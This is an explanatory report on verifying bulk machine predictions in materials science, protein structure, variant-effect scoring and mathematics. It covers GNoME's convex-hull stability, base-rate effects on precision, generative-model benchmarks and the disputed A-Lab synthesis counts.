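# Verifying bulk machine predictions in science: crystals, protein structures, variant effects and conjectures

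## What the four fields predict in bulk, and what checking a prediction means

Bulk prediction means using computer models to produce more scientific claims than experts can examine one by one. Materials scientists use it to propose new crystals, structural biologists to work out the shapes of proteins, clinical geneticists to estimate which DNA changes cause disease, and mathematicians, most recently, to obtain proofs of open problems. Making and characterising a single new crystal can take a chemist months, so testing several hundred thousand by hand is impractical. Each field has developed its own ways of deciding which outputs to believe, and these differ considerably in what they test and how well.

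### What the collections hold

A predicted crystal consists of a chemical formula, a position for every atom and a calculated energy. The best-known collection comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind neural network that picks out promising candidates for density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known phases with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest-energy mixtures form a surface called the convex hull, and materials scientists measure how far a crystal's energy lies above it. A crystal at zero distance is predicted to be stable at absolute zero.

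Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million structures that fell below the hull as it stood before their work. Because the new crystals also compete with one another, the team redrew the hull with all of them included. That left 381,000 new entries on the hull, for a total of 421,000 stable crystals. Decades of experiments had supplied about 20,000. In August 2024 DeepMind expanded the release to more than 520,000 materials on or very near the hull, according to the project's data repository, Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023). By June 2026 the Materials Project, a large public database of calculated materials, had added about 117,000 GNoME crystals, according to the changelog in its *Database Versions*. Alexandria, an independent database, is bigger by some measures. It contains 5.8 million calculated structures,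 with 175,000 on its own hull, according to Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) in *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*.

Protein structure predictions are far more numerous. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives each position a confidence score called pLDDT. The public AlphaFold Database, which DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), holds 241,070,489 predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. The previous full release had 214.7 million. The database follows UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, so between the two releases EMBL-EBI added 65.7 million structures and removed 39.3 million whose sequences UniProt had retired.

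Most of these entries show a single protein chain. In March 2026 EMBL-EBI added complexes, in which two chains bind to each other. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted about 31 million complexes and released the 1.75 million they considered high-confidence (*AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*).

In genetics the typical output is a single number. A missense variant is a DNA change that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another, and Google DeepMind (2023) counted 71 million possible ones in humans. Researchers have found more than 4 million of these in people, but experts had classified only 2% of those found as harmful or harmless. AlphaMissense, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold, gives all 71 million a score between 0 and 1. DeepMind announced a wider table in *a catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases*. It covers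 all 216 million possible swaps of one amino acid for another, including those that no single-letter DNA change can produce.

Mathematics has the smallest collection and the longest items. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), they address 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had posed to the model. One manuscript, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An expert can easily need longer than that to read one.

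Machines also work on conjectures, general statements that nobody has proved. The problems in *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of theorem-proving models, come from 2,649 open conjectures about integer sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a Gemini model to select 500 and translate them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

### Correct, as announced, and new

People who call a prediction "checked" may mean that it is correct, that what was verified matches the claim in the headline, or that it is new. A prediction can meet one of these standards and fail another, and all four fields have examples.

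*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) singles out the crystal TbSmSeO₂ from the GNoME entries. The prediction puts terbium and samarium on separate sites in the lattice. DFT models small repeating units at absolute zero, so it will find some ordered arrangement with the lowest energy, and the calculation may be sound. But the two ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so at the temperatures where chemists make such compounds, they would almost certainly share the sites at random. The synthesized crystal would then be disordered, unlike the one in the database, and would have the structure of a lanthanum compound that chemists already know.

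The prediction of K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ has a milder problem, which is that few chemists would have found it surprising. Cheetham and Seshadri noticed that a known phosphate has virtually the same structure, with phosphorus in place of arsenic. Chemists know that arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, so the prediction may well be right.

The publicity for GNoME went beyond what either entry could support. Merchant and Cubuk wrote in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023) that the project had multiplied the number of "technologically viable materials" known to humanity. That claim was based on energy calculations. Nobody had established a use for most of the crystals, and Cheetham and Seshadri point out that in their field a compound is normally called a "material" only once it has a use.

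For proteins, the gap is often between a single chain and the protein as it exists in a cell. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime mould protein whose single chain looked disordered, with no stable shape. When researchers modelled two copies together, the chains intertwined, and each contributed half of a stable fold. The first model may have been accurate for the chain alone, but a biologist would have been wrong to take it for the structure of the working protein. The paired model is also a prediction, so it does not settle the matter. The predicted structures are also less novel than the entry counts suggest. Han and colleagues grouped 1.81 million predicted complexes by structural similarity into 224,862 clusters, about one for every eight entries.

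For variants, a label can overstate how certain a prediction is. *File descriptions* (2023), the notes that accompany DeepMind's AlphaMissense data, describes the score as interpretable as the probability that a variant is clinically pathogenic, meaning disease-causing. The notes label every variant scoring above 0.564 "likely pathogenic". If the score is exactly as good as described, a variant at 0.57 has a 43% chance of being harmless, yet it carries a label that clinical laboratories use for much greater certainty. Whether the score is new hardly matters here, since a patient benefits just as much from a correct answer that someone else had already found.

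In mathematics, a correct result earns little credit unless it is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, recounts a screening of 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. The researchers classed 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Because the 13 include answers found in the literature, and the 700 include solved problems still listed as open, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving conjectures.

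A formal proof can also cover less than the manuscript's title suggests. One OpenAI manuscript claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, finds that the accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. The corollary is itself an achievement, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title would naturally assume that the whole conjecture had been checked.

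A theorem can be correct and new while its announcement is wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI's model proved that at least one group, in the algebraic sense, lacks a property called soficity, settling a long-standing question. The company had said that the problems in its batch had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI later corrected the wording.

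### Ground truth and the base rate

Ground truth is the measurement, record or proof against which researchers judge a prediction. It is usually an experimental structure for a protein, a clinical record or laboratory test for a variant, and a proof for a theorem. Sometimes researchers use a stand-in, such as a calculation. Merchant and colleagues reported a "hit rate" above 80% for GNoME's final structural models, meaning that DFT calculations confirmed more than 80% of the crystals the network picked. The hit rate does not measure how many of those crystals a chemist could make.

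Given a ground truth, three numbers describe a method that sorts items into positive and negative:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the method calls positive. Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the method calls negative.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the method's positive calls that really are positive. Machine-learning researchers call it precision, and the GNoME hit rate is an example.

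Someone choosing crystals to synthesise or variants to act on mostly cares about positive predictive value. Unfortunately it is not a property of the method alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are truly positive to begin with. Writing *p* for the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a method has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a researcher runs it on 10,000 items.

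| Truly positive | True positives found | False positives | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The method is equally good in every row. The first row has so many negatives that, with a 5% error rate among them, the false positives outnumber the real finds.

Bulk predictions tend to fall near the top of that table. Cavignac and colleagues made candidate crystals by swapping elements in known stable or nearly stable compounds, ran DFT on a random sample of the unfiltered candidates, and found 0.8% on the hull. At that base rate, about 13% of the imaginary 95% method's positive predictions would be right. Of the candidates their best filter picked, 27% were on the hull. The definition of "positive" also matters. Of the current workflow's selections, 99% are within 100 meV per atom of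 the hull, compared with 36% of the unfiltered candidates, but only 15% are on the hull itself.

A method can look more precise than it will be in use if its test set has a larger share of positives than the data it is later applied to. Han and colleagues tested their main cut-off for protein complexes on 1,968 experimental structures of paired identical chains and 2,211 of single chains. The cut-off had a precision of 86% and caught 66% of the pairs, which implies that it also passed about 10% of the single chains. True pairs made up nearly half of the test set. If only one protein in ten formed such a pair, precision would fall to about 43% at the same error rates. Han and colleagues applied two further filters before release, which should help, though it is hard to say by how much. The same caution applies to DeepMind's claim for AlphaMissense. The company classified 89% of variants using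 a threshold that gave 90% precision "on a database of known disease variants", but the mix of harmful and harmless variants in that database may not match the mix among all 71 million.

Error rates can also differ between collections. *Matbench Discovery*, a benchmark for models that predict crystal stability, warns that a model with small energy errors can still produce many false positives, because most materials lie close to the hull, where such errors can put a crystal on the wrong side.

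Calibration applies to scores, whereas the other measures apply to yes-or-no calls. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right, so about 90% of items scored 90% turn out right. This lets a user choose a cut-off based on how serious a mistake would be. But a program that gave every crystal in the Alexandria sample a 0.8% chance of stability would be perfectly calibrated and still useless, because it wouldn't distinguish stable crystals from unstable ones. Calibration also depends on the population. If half the variants in the calibration set were harmful, the scores will be too high in a set where only a few are.

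### The means of checking

The four fields check predictions in seven main ways. Calculation means recomputing the predicted quantity with a slower, more trusted method, such as DFT for a crystal's energy. A confidence score is the model's own estimate of how far off each output may be. In a blind contest, organisers collect predictions before the experimental answers are public and then compare the two. To set a calibrated threshold, experts use cases with known answers to work out how strong the evidence from each score range is. A mass experiment measures thousands of items together, such as nearly every variant of one gene in a single laboratory assay. A runnable check lets anyone with a computer test whether an explicit mathematical object has the claimed property. In a formal proof, a person or a machine writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel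 verifies each one.

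## Calculated stability as the first test of a predicted crystal

Materials scientists can test the stability of hundreds of thousands of crystals without making any of them, by calculating each crystal's energy and comparing it with the energies of competing phases.

DFT keeps the calculation manageable by working with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking how every electron affects every other. Part of the energy then has no known exact formula, so researchers use an approximation called a functional, and many bulk searches use one named PBE. A DFT program also "relaxes" the crystal by moving the atoms step by step until the forces on them almost vanish. These calculations take much less effort than a synthesis but still use a lot of computing time. DFT takes up to 45% of the computing time on the British supercomputer Archer2, according to *Matbench Discovery*, so researchers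 prefer to discard unpromising candidates with a faster model first.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

The formation energy of a compound is its energy minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. Researchers give it in electronvolts (eV) per atom, and small differences in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. A negative value means the compound has a lower energy than its separate elements, but it may still be unstable, because the same elements may form other compounds with even lower energy.

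Suppose two elements, A and B, have one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom. Pure A and pure B are at zero by definition. A predicted crystal, A₃B, is at −0.27 eV per atom. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would then be at −0.50 and half at zero, for an average of −0.25, which is the height of the hull at that composition. The candidate is 20 meV per atom lower, so it counts as stable.

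Later someone finds A₂B at −0.40. The four atoms of A₃B could then become one unit of A₂B and one atom of A, with an average of (3 × −0.40 + 0) / 4 = −0.30. The candidate is now 30 meV above the hull, although its own energy hasn't changed.

A calculation error could also have reversed the first verdict. If DFT had put the candidate 40 meV too low, its real energy would be −0.23, above the original hull. Errors in the competitors' energies matter too, as the last row shows.

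| Situation | Energy of A₃B (eV/atom) | Hull at A₃B (eV/atom) | Position of A₃B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only AB known | −0.27 | −0.25 | 20 meV below |
| A₂B found at −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.30 | 30 meV above |
| Only AB known, A₃B really 40 meV higher | −0.23 | −0.25 | 20 meV above |
| Only AB known, AB really 60 meV lower | −0.27 | −0.28 | 10 meV above |

With three or more elements there are more possible competitors, but the comparison works the same way.

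### How GNoME chose its crystals

Aykol (2024), a member of the GNoME team, divides the search into proposing candidates, pre-processing them, filtering them with a model and confirming them with DFT. One pipeline proposed candidates with structures similar to those of known crystals, and the other started from chemical formulas and took a more random approach.

The filter was a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as a set of atoms with links between them and predicts its stability. DeepMind first trained it on data from the Materials Project, then improved it through active learning. In each round, the team ran DFT on the candidates that the network predicted to be stable, added the results to the training data, and retrained the network for the next round.

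Merchant and Cubuk give two success rates for GNoME. The hit rate, the share of the network's picks that DFT confirmed, rose from under 10% to over 80% during the project. The second rate comes from Matbench Discovery, a benchmark in which models sort a fixed set of crystals that somebody else generated. GNoME scored 80% on it, compared with about 50% for the best earlier model.

Neither rate measures how often the calculations agree with nature. *Energy-GNoME* (2024), a database of GNoME crystals selected for energy applications, describes the network as "trained and validated with DFT". If DFT calculates energies that are 50 meV too low for some family of compounds, the network will learn the error and pick crystals from that family, and DFT will confirm them as stable. A high hit rate is therefore good evidence that the network saves computing time, but much weaker evidence that the crystals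 exist.

The current *Matbench Discovery* leaderboard includes an interatomic potential trained on GNoME's data. An interatomic potential is a fast model that predicts a crystal's energy and the forces on its atoms, so it can relax the crystal without DFT. This one has an average error of 35 meV per atom relative to DFT, and 84% of the crystals it predicts to be stable are stable by DFT. In the A₃B example, an error of that size would have been enough to reverse the conclusion about stability.

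### What a hull at absolute zero omits

The Materials Project warns users that its energies above hull are only a guide. It puts the precision of the calculations at "several meV" and adds that, because of the method itself, "errors can be significant in certain chemistries". A margin of 20 meV therefore exceeds the numerical noise but may not exceed the error of the functional. The project considers energies above hull of more than 200 meV per atom very large and a sign that chemists may not be able to make the crystal, but it notes that this ceiling varies a lot with the chemistry.

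Functionals have known biases. PBE overestimates the dimensions of most crystals by 1–3% and handles the weak forces between layers in layered crystals badly. The Materials Project corrects its energies for certain elements by fitting them to experiments, and a 2021 revision of these corrections reduced the overall error in formation energy by 7%. It is also recalculating its crystals with a newer functional, r²SCAN. By June 2026 it had recalculated about 26% of the non-GNoME crystals but had not yet merged the results into its main collection.

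Other errors come from simple faults in inputs or software. In 2023 the project temporarily withdrew every compound containing ytterbium because one input to the calculations had produced wrong energies. In 2019 a software fault made the published energy above hull wrong by more than 50 meV per atom for about 7% of materials.

Even an exact calculated energy would not account for temperature. At absolute zero, the arrangement with the lowest energy is the most stable. At higher temperatures, stability also depends on entropy, which is roughly the number of ways the atoms can vibrate or arrange themselves. Entropy can stabilise a crystal that lies above the hull or destabilise one that lies on it, but calculating it for every candidate would take too much computation.

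Bulk DFT calculations use small repeating units, which keep them from representing disorder of the kind expected in TbSmSeO₂. These small units can also trap the relaxation at a point where the forces vanish but a slight distortion would lower the energy. Researchers can detect this by calculating the crystal's vibrations, but *Matbench Discovery* notes that they often skip this step in large searches because it takes a lot of computation.

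The hull also doesn't account for kinetics, the speed at which atoms can rearrange. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it has a higher energy than graphite. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, point out that many compounds chemists have made are unstable according to DFT calculations, and that even crystals on the hull can be hard to synthesise.

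Competitors that nobody has calculated yet, like A₂B in the example, can also make a large difference. Redrawing the hull removed about five-sixths of GNoME's 2.2 million crystals. In the test set of *Matbench Discovery*, about 33,000 crystals lie on or below the older Materials Project hull, but only about 20,000 stay on the hull when they compete with one another.

### Why small errors produce many false positives

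*Matbench Discovery* measures how well a fast model can stand in for DFT. Its original rules allowed models to train on a 2022 version of the Materials Project, with about 154,000 crystals. The test set, called WBM, came from a separate group of researchers, who swapped chemically similar elements into Materials Project crystals and ran DFT on the results. They did this five times, starting each new round from the stable products of the previous one, so the later crystals tend to be less like the training data.

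The benchmark's test set contains 215,488 crystals, excluding duplicates and matches with the training set. Of these, 32,942, or about 15%, count as stable. A model receives each crystal in its unrelaxed form and has to predict how far the relaxed crystal will lie from the hull. Giving it the relaxed form would defeat the purpose, since getting that form requires running DFT.

MACE, a potential from 2023, has an average error of 57 meV per atom on this test and correctly classifies 88% of the crystals as stable or unstable. Yet 42% of the crystals it predicts to be stable are unstable. Unstable crystals outnumber stable ones by more than five to one, and an error of 57 meV can easily make a crystal 30 meV above the hull appear stable. The paper uses the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull.

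All the models in the first round also predicted too many stable crystals, which the paper attributes to the unusually high share of stable ones in their training data, the Materials Project. DFT has an advantage that its average error doesn't reflect, because its errors tend to be systematic and partly cancel when researchers compare similar compounds, whereas a network's errors are more random.

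A lower average error does not always make a model better at identifying stable crystals. One modification of CGCNN, an older network, cut its average error from 138 to 113 meV per atom, but the share of its "stable" predictions that were correct fell from 44% to 39%. The modified network's predictions clustered more tightly around the hull, where small errors are most likely to change whether a crystal is classed as stable.

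The models have since become much better. The top entry on the *Matbench Discovery* leaderboard, dated October 31, 2026, has an average error of 17 meV per atom and a positive predictive value of 93%. Its scores imply that it wrongly passes about 2,300 of the 182,546 unstable crystals, or 1.3%. The positive predictive value is that high partly because 15% of the crystals in the test set are stable. Among the unfiltered candidates that Cavignac and colleagues sampled for Alexandria, where 0.8% were on the hull, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 38%. The true figure might be higher if more of those candidates than of the test crystals lie far above the hull and are easy to reject.

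A user who doesn't need every stable crystal can avoid most of the false positives by starting with the crystals predicted to be stable by the largest margins. For the best model in the benchmark's first round, 77% of all predictions of stability were correct, compared with about 97% for the 10,000 crystals it ranked most stable.

### Stable, unique and novel

Generative models learn patterns from databases of known crystals and then generate candidate crystals. Such a model could get a high stability score just by reproducing its training data, so researchers count the outputs that are stable, unique and novel (SUN). A crystal is unique if it does not duplicate another output, and novel if it has no match in a reference database.

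The result depends heavily on what counts as stable. The paper introducing MatterGen, a generative model, reported a SUN rate of about 38%, counting crystals up to 100 meV per atom above the hull as stable. Szymanski and Bartel retrained the model, ran DFT on 500 of its novel crystals, and found 3.0% on the hull. They attribute the gap mainly to their stricter threshold.

They gave five other methods the same test. The best was ion exchange, an older technique that swaps elements in known compounds, with 9.2% of its crystals on the hull. Putting random elements into known structure types gave 1.4%. Ion exchange can never produce a new structure type, whereas 7.2% of MatterGen's crystals had one. But none of the crystals with new structure types, from any of the models, was stable.

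Szymanski and Bartel also filtered the outputs with CHGNet, a fast potential, before running DFT. This raised the stability rate of one generative model, FTCP, from 2.0% to 22.4%. The filter helped much less with MatterGen and another diffusion model, CDVAE, whose rates ended up between 3.8% and 8.8%. CHGNet's average error was about 155 meV per atom on the crystals from those two models, compared with 47 meV on those from ion exchange. The filter seems to be least reliable on unfamiliar crystals, which are the main reason to use a generative model.

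In *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) compared 12 generative models, using 2,500 crystals from each except one, which supplied 1,000. They averaged the energies above hull from three fast potentials instead of running DFT. They built a separate hull for each potential from its own energies, so that its biases would partly cancel. The hulls cover about 5 million known and hypothetical structures. The table shows three of the models and three comparison sets.

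| Source of the crystals | Stable | Novel | Stable, unique and novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLaID++ | 6.4% | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| WyFormer-DFT | 1.5% | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| MatterGen | 0.5% | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Random elements in known structures | 0.1% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Ion substitution, filtered with DFT | 7.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Crystals already made | 2.2% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

No model's SUN (stable, unique and novel) rate exceeded 1%, and the models that generated more stable crystals generally generated fewer novel ones. PLaID++'s crystals were close to known compounds, while MatterGen's were less similar to them and less stable. MatterGen did best under a looser standard, with 15.8% of its outputs unique, novel and no more than 100 meV above the hull.

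I wouldn't attribute the low rates to the generative models alone, because the rates in the last two rows of the table are also low.

Only 2.2% of the crystals that chemists have already made count as stable here, though another 63% lie within 100 meV of the hull. The ion-substituted crystals had all been on the Materials Project's hull according to DFT, but only 7.5% of them count as stable here. Part of the drop comes from comparing them with a larger reference set of competing crystals. When Betala and colleagues used a smaller reference set, PLaID++'s stability rate rose from 6.4% to 27.2%.

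Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, object to yes-or-no cut-offs. With a limit of 100 meV, a crystal at 99 gets full credit, while crystals at 101 and 1,000 both get zero. The usual matching program also gives only a yes or a no, so a tiny shift in the atoms can make a duplicate count as new. The uniqueness score also depends on the order of the crystals, although shuffling 10,000 of them changed it only in the fourth decimal place.

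Their alternative starts by measuring the distance between two crystals on a scale from 0 to 1, combining differences in composition and structure. A crystal's uniqueness is its average distance from the other outputs, and its novelty is its distance from the nearest training crystal. Its stability score falls smoothly as its energy above hull rises. Users can choose how to weight the three parts.

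The choice of distance still involves judgement. With the default weights, two forms of zinc oxide that differ in structure are 0.11 apart, while zinc oxide and gallium nitride that share a structure are 0.70 apart. Someone looking for new structure types would want different weights. The continuous score is useful for ranking candidates, but it isn't a probability, and it relies on the same hull.

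### Probabilities and synthesizability scores

The Materials Project gives an energy above hull for each crystal, but a chemist deciding what to make would ideally have a calibrated probability. The closest thing to one in the project's documentation is an uncertainty estimate, introduced in 2021, for the corrections that the project fits to experiments. The estimate covers uncertainty in the experimental data and in the fit.

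In principle, researchers can turn an energy uncertainty into a probability. If the 20 meV margin of A₃B had a standard error of 25 meV, with normally distributed errors, the crystal would have about a 79% chance of really lying below the known hull. But this probability doesn't account for undiscovered competitors such as A₂B, disorder or kinetics.

Disagreement between models is another way to estimate the error. Betala and colleagues report the spread of their three potentials along with the average. A wide spread is a useful warning, but the potentials can share a bias, so they may agree and still be wrong. They caution that even the average can differ systematically from DFT, especially near the hull.

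Synthesizability scores estimate more directly whether chemists could make a crystal, by comparing it with those they have made. Positive examples are plentiful, with over 320,000 structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), according to *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025). Failures are harder to identify because chemists seldom publish them, and a crystal may be unreported only because nobody has tried to make it. Some models therefore treat unreported crystals as unlabelled rather than as failures.

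*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applies two such scores to 554,054 GNoME crystals within 1 meV per atom of the hull. One score is based on the symmetry of the atoms' positions, and the other on the whole structure. With a cut-off of 0.5, 347,833 crystals pass on the structure score, and 92,310 pass on both. So five out of six of these crystals fail the combined test, although all are stable or very nearly stable by DFT.

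To check the scores, the researchers found 17 GNoME crystals that the ICSD listed as recently made. Eleven of them, or 65%, passed on both scores, compared with 17% of the whole collection. The scores therefore seem to carry some information, although chemists tend to make compounds similar to known ones, which would favour any score based on similarity. With only 17 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 41% to 83%. The test included no crystals that chemists had tried and failed to make, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how many of the 92,310 crystals chemists could make.

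## Predicted crystals compared with experiment

A chemist usually tests a predicted crystal by grinding together powders that contain the right elements, heating them for hours, and working out what has formed. The best-known disputes over machine-predicted crystals have been about the last step.

### What a powder pattern can show

The standard method is powder X-ray diffraction. The chemist directs X-rays of one wavelength, λ, at the powder and records how strongly it scatters them at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect strongly only at angles θ where *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ for a whole number *n*, because the waves from successive layers reinforce each other at those angles. The resulting graph has a row of peaks, whose positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit and whose heights depend on which atoms sit where. The grains of a powder point in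 all directions, so the graph loses much of the three-dimensional information, and different structures can give the same pattern.

Chemists use Rietveld refinement to compare the pattern with a proposed structure. A program calculates the pattern the structure would produce, then adjusts the dimensions, the atomic positions, the peak shapes and, for a mixture, the proportions of the ingredients until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one.

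The program can only assess the structures it is given. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress that no goodness-of-fit number can show that a structure is even approximately right. A slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the score as much as a missing peak, even though a missing peak may mean the whole structure is wrong. They argue that anyone claiming a new compound should show that it fits the data better than the known compounds that could form from the same ingredients.

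Confirming a predicted crystal is hardest when the new compound is supposed to be an ordered version of a disordered one. If two metals take separate sites instead of sharing them at random, the repeating unit usually becomes larger or less symmetric, which adds peaks to the diffraction pattern or changes their heights. The Materials Project predicted an ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ with an extra peak near 21°, but a sample made by a robotic laboratory lacked that peak. The dimensions of the sample's repeating unit also matched those of a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

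Other cases are less clear. Electrons scatter X-rays, so elements with similar numbers of electrons are difficult to distinguish. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, and Leeman and colleagues calculated almost identical patterns for the ordered and disordered forms of an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering would add no peaks and would barely change the heights of the existing ones. Ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should have a distinctive peak at 9.3°, but the published measurement started at 10°. Neutron diffraction can sometimes settle such cases, and so can X-ray diffraction if someone can grow a single crystal.

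Thermodynamics gives a reason to expect disorder. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give the entropy of ideal random mixing, which per site is

*S* = −*k* Σ *xᵢ* ln *xᵢ*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *xᵢ* is the share of sites occupied by element *i*. For an equal mixture of two elements this is *k* ln 2. In TbSmSeO₂, the GNoME crystal with terbium and samarium on separate sites, two of every five atoms could mix. At 1,000 °C, mixing would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. The ordered form would therefore need an energy advantage of more than 30 meV per atom to survive, which seems unlikely for two such similar ions. The formula assumes that every arrangement has the same energy, and real materials rarely behave so simply. Peng and Zhong describe order as a matter of degree, with many materials somewhere between fully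 ordered and fully random.

### GNoME's crystals and known compounds

Merchant and colleagues reported that 736 of GNoME's structures matched ones that other researchers obtained independently by experiment. Such a match is good evidence when the experiment came after the prediction. GNoME's training data used a 2021 snapshot of the ICSD, the database of experimental crystal structures, so the network could not have copied a compound first reported in 2022.

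The 736 matches are about 0.2% of the 381,000 stable crystals that GNoME added. That is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others and the count leaves out failed attempts. The matches show that some of the predicted crystals are real, but they can't be used to estimate what share are.

Cheetham and Seshadri instead sampled the list. They first checked the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a smaller collection, the GNoME Explorer, for obvious problems. Because that search was selective, they then picked 10 compounds at random from the 384,870 in the main database. They found a known structural relative in the ICSD for all 10, but only one had the same symmetry as its relative. The known structures were usually more symmetric, a difference they attribute to artificial ordering in the predictions.

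One of the 10 was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar elements in the periodic table, so a chemist would expect them to share sites in the crystal, and niobium would probably join them. If the three metals are treated as one, the crystal is a version of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. The entry whose symmetry did match, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, belongs to a common family of alloys, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the method could find new compositions within it.

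All ten sampled GNoME crystals had a known relative, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be as low as 70%. The comparison also relies on the judgement of two experienced chemists, who did not make any of the compounds. But they found the same pattern when they counted symmetries across the whole database. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for about a third of entries. Of the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

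Some of the other predictions may be correct but of little use. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of radioactive elements that do not occur in usable quantities, such as actinium, promethium and protactinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11% of the database, and few laboratories will ever be able to check them.

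### The A-Lab's changing count

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested predicted compounds by trying to make them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the work in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They started with 58 targets from the Materials Project, all on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They cross-checked the targets against Google DeepMind's data and chose only compounds that should survive in air.

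For each target, models trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Software then identified the compounds and ran an automated Rietveld refinement. If the target made up half the product or less, another program proposed different ingredients. After 17 days the team announced 41 novel compounds. Two more targets formed after researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them further.

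Leeman and colleagues examined all 43. They had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, which they admit gave them poorer data than the original. In 36 cases the A-Lab had reported the target as the main product, and in the other seven as less than half. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
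| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| A different structure used for the fit than the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The first row includes five lead antimony oxides whose disordered forms chemists described in 1985 and 1986. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other chemists had already reported all three, so Leeman's group concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

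In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the results. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds.

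It is a coincidence that both groups arrived at the number 36. The counts are related as follows:

| Count | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| 41 of 58 | The original claim, for the robots alone |
| 43 of 58 | The 41 plus two made after regrinding by hand |
| 36 of 58 | Those of the 43 that the A-Lab reported as the main product |
| 3 of 58 | Those that Leeman and colleagues accept as made, none of them new |
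| 40 of 57 | The original 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| 36 of 57 | The 40 without the four inconclusive cases |

The gap between 3 and 36 comes largely from different definitions of making the target. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered structure or a partly disordered version, since DFT databases contain only ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues reject this, pointing out that disorder can change how a compound conducts electricity, responds to magnetic fields or speeds up reactions.

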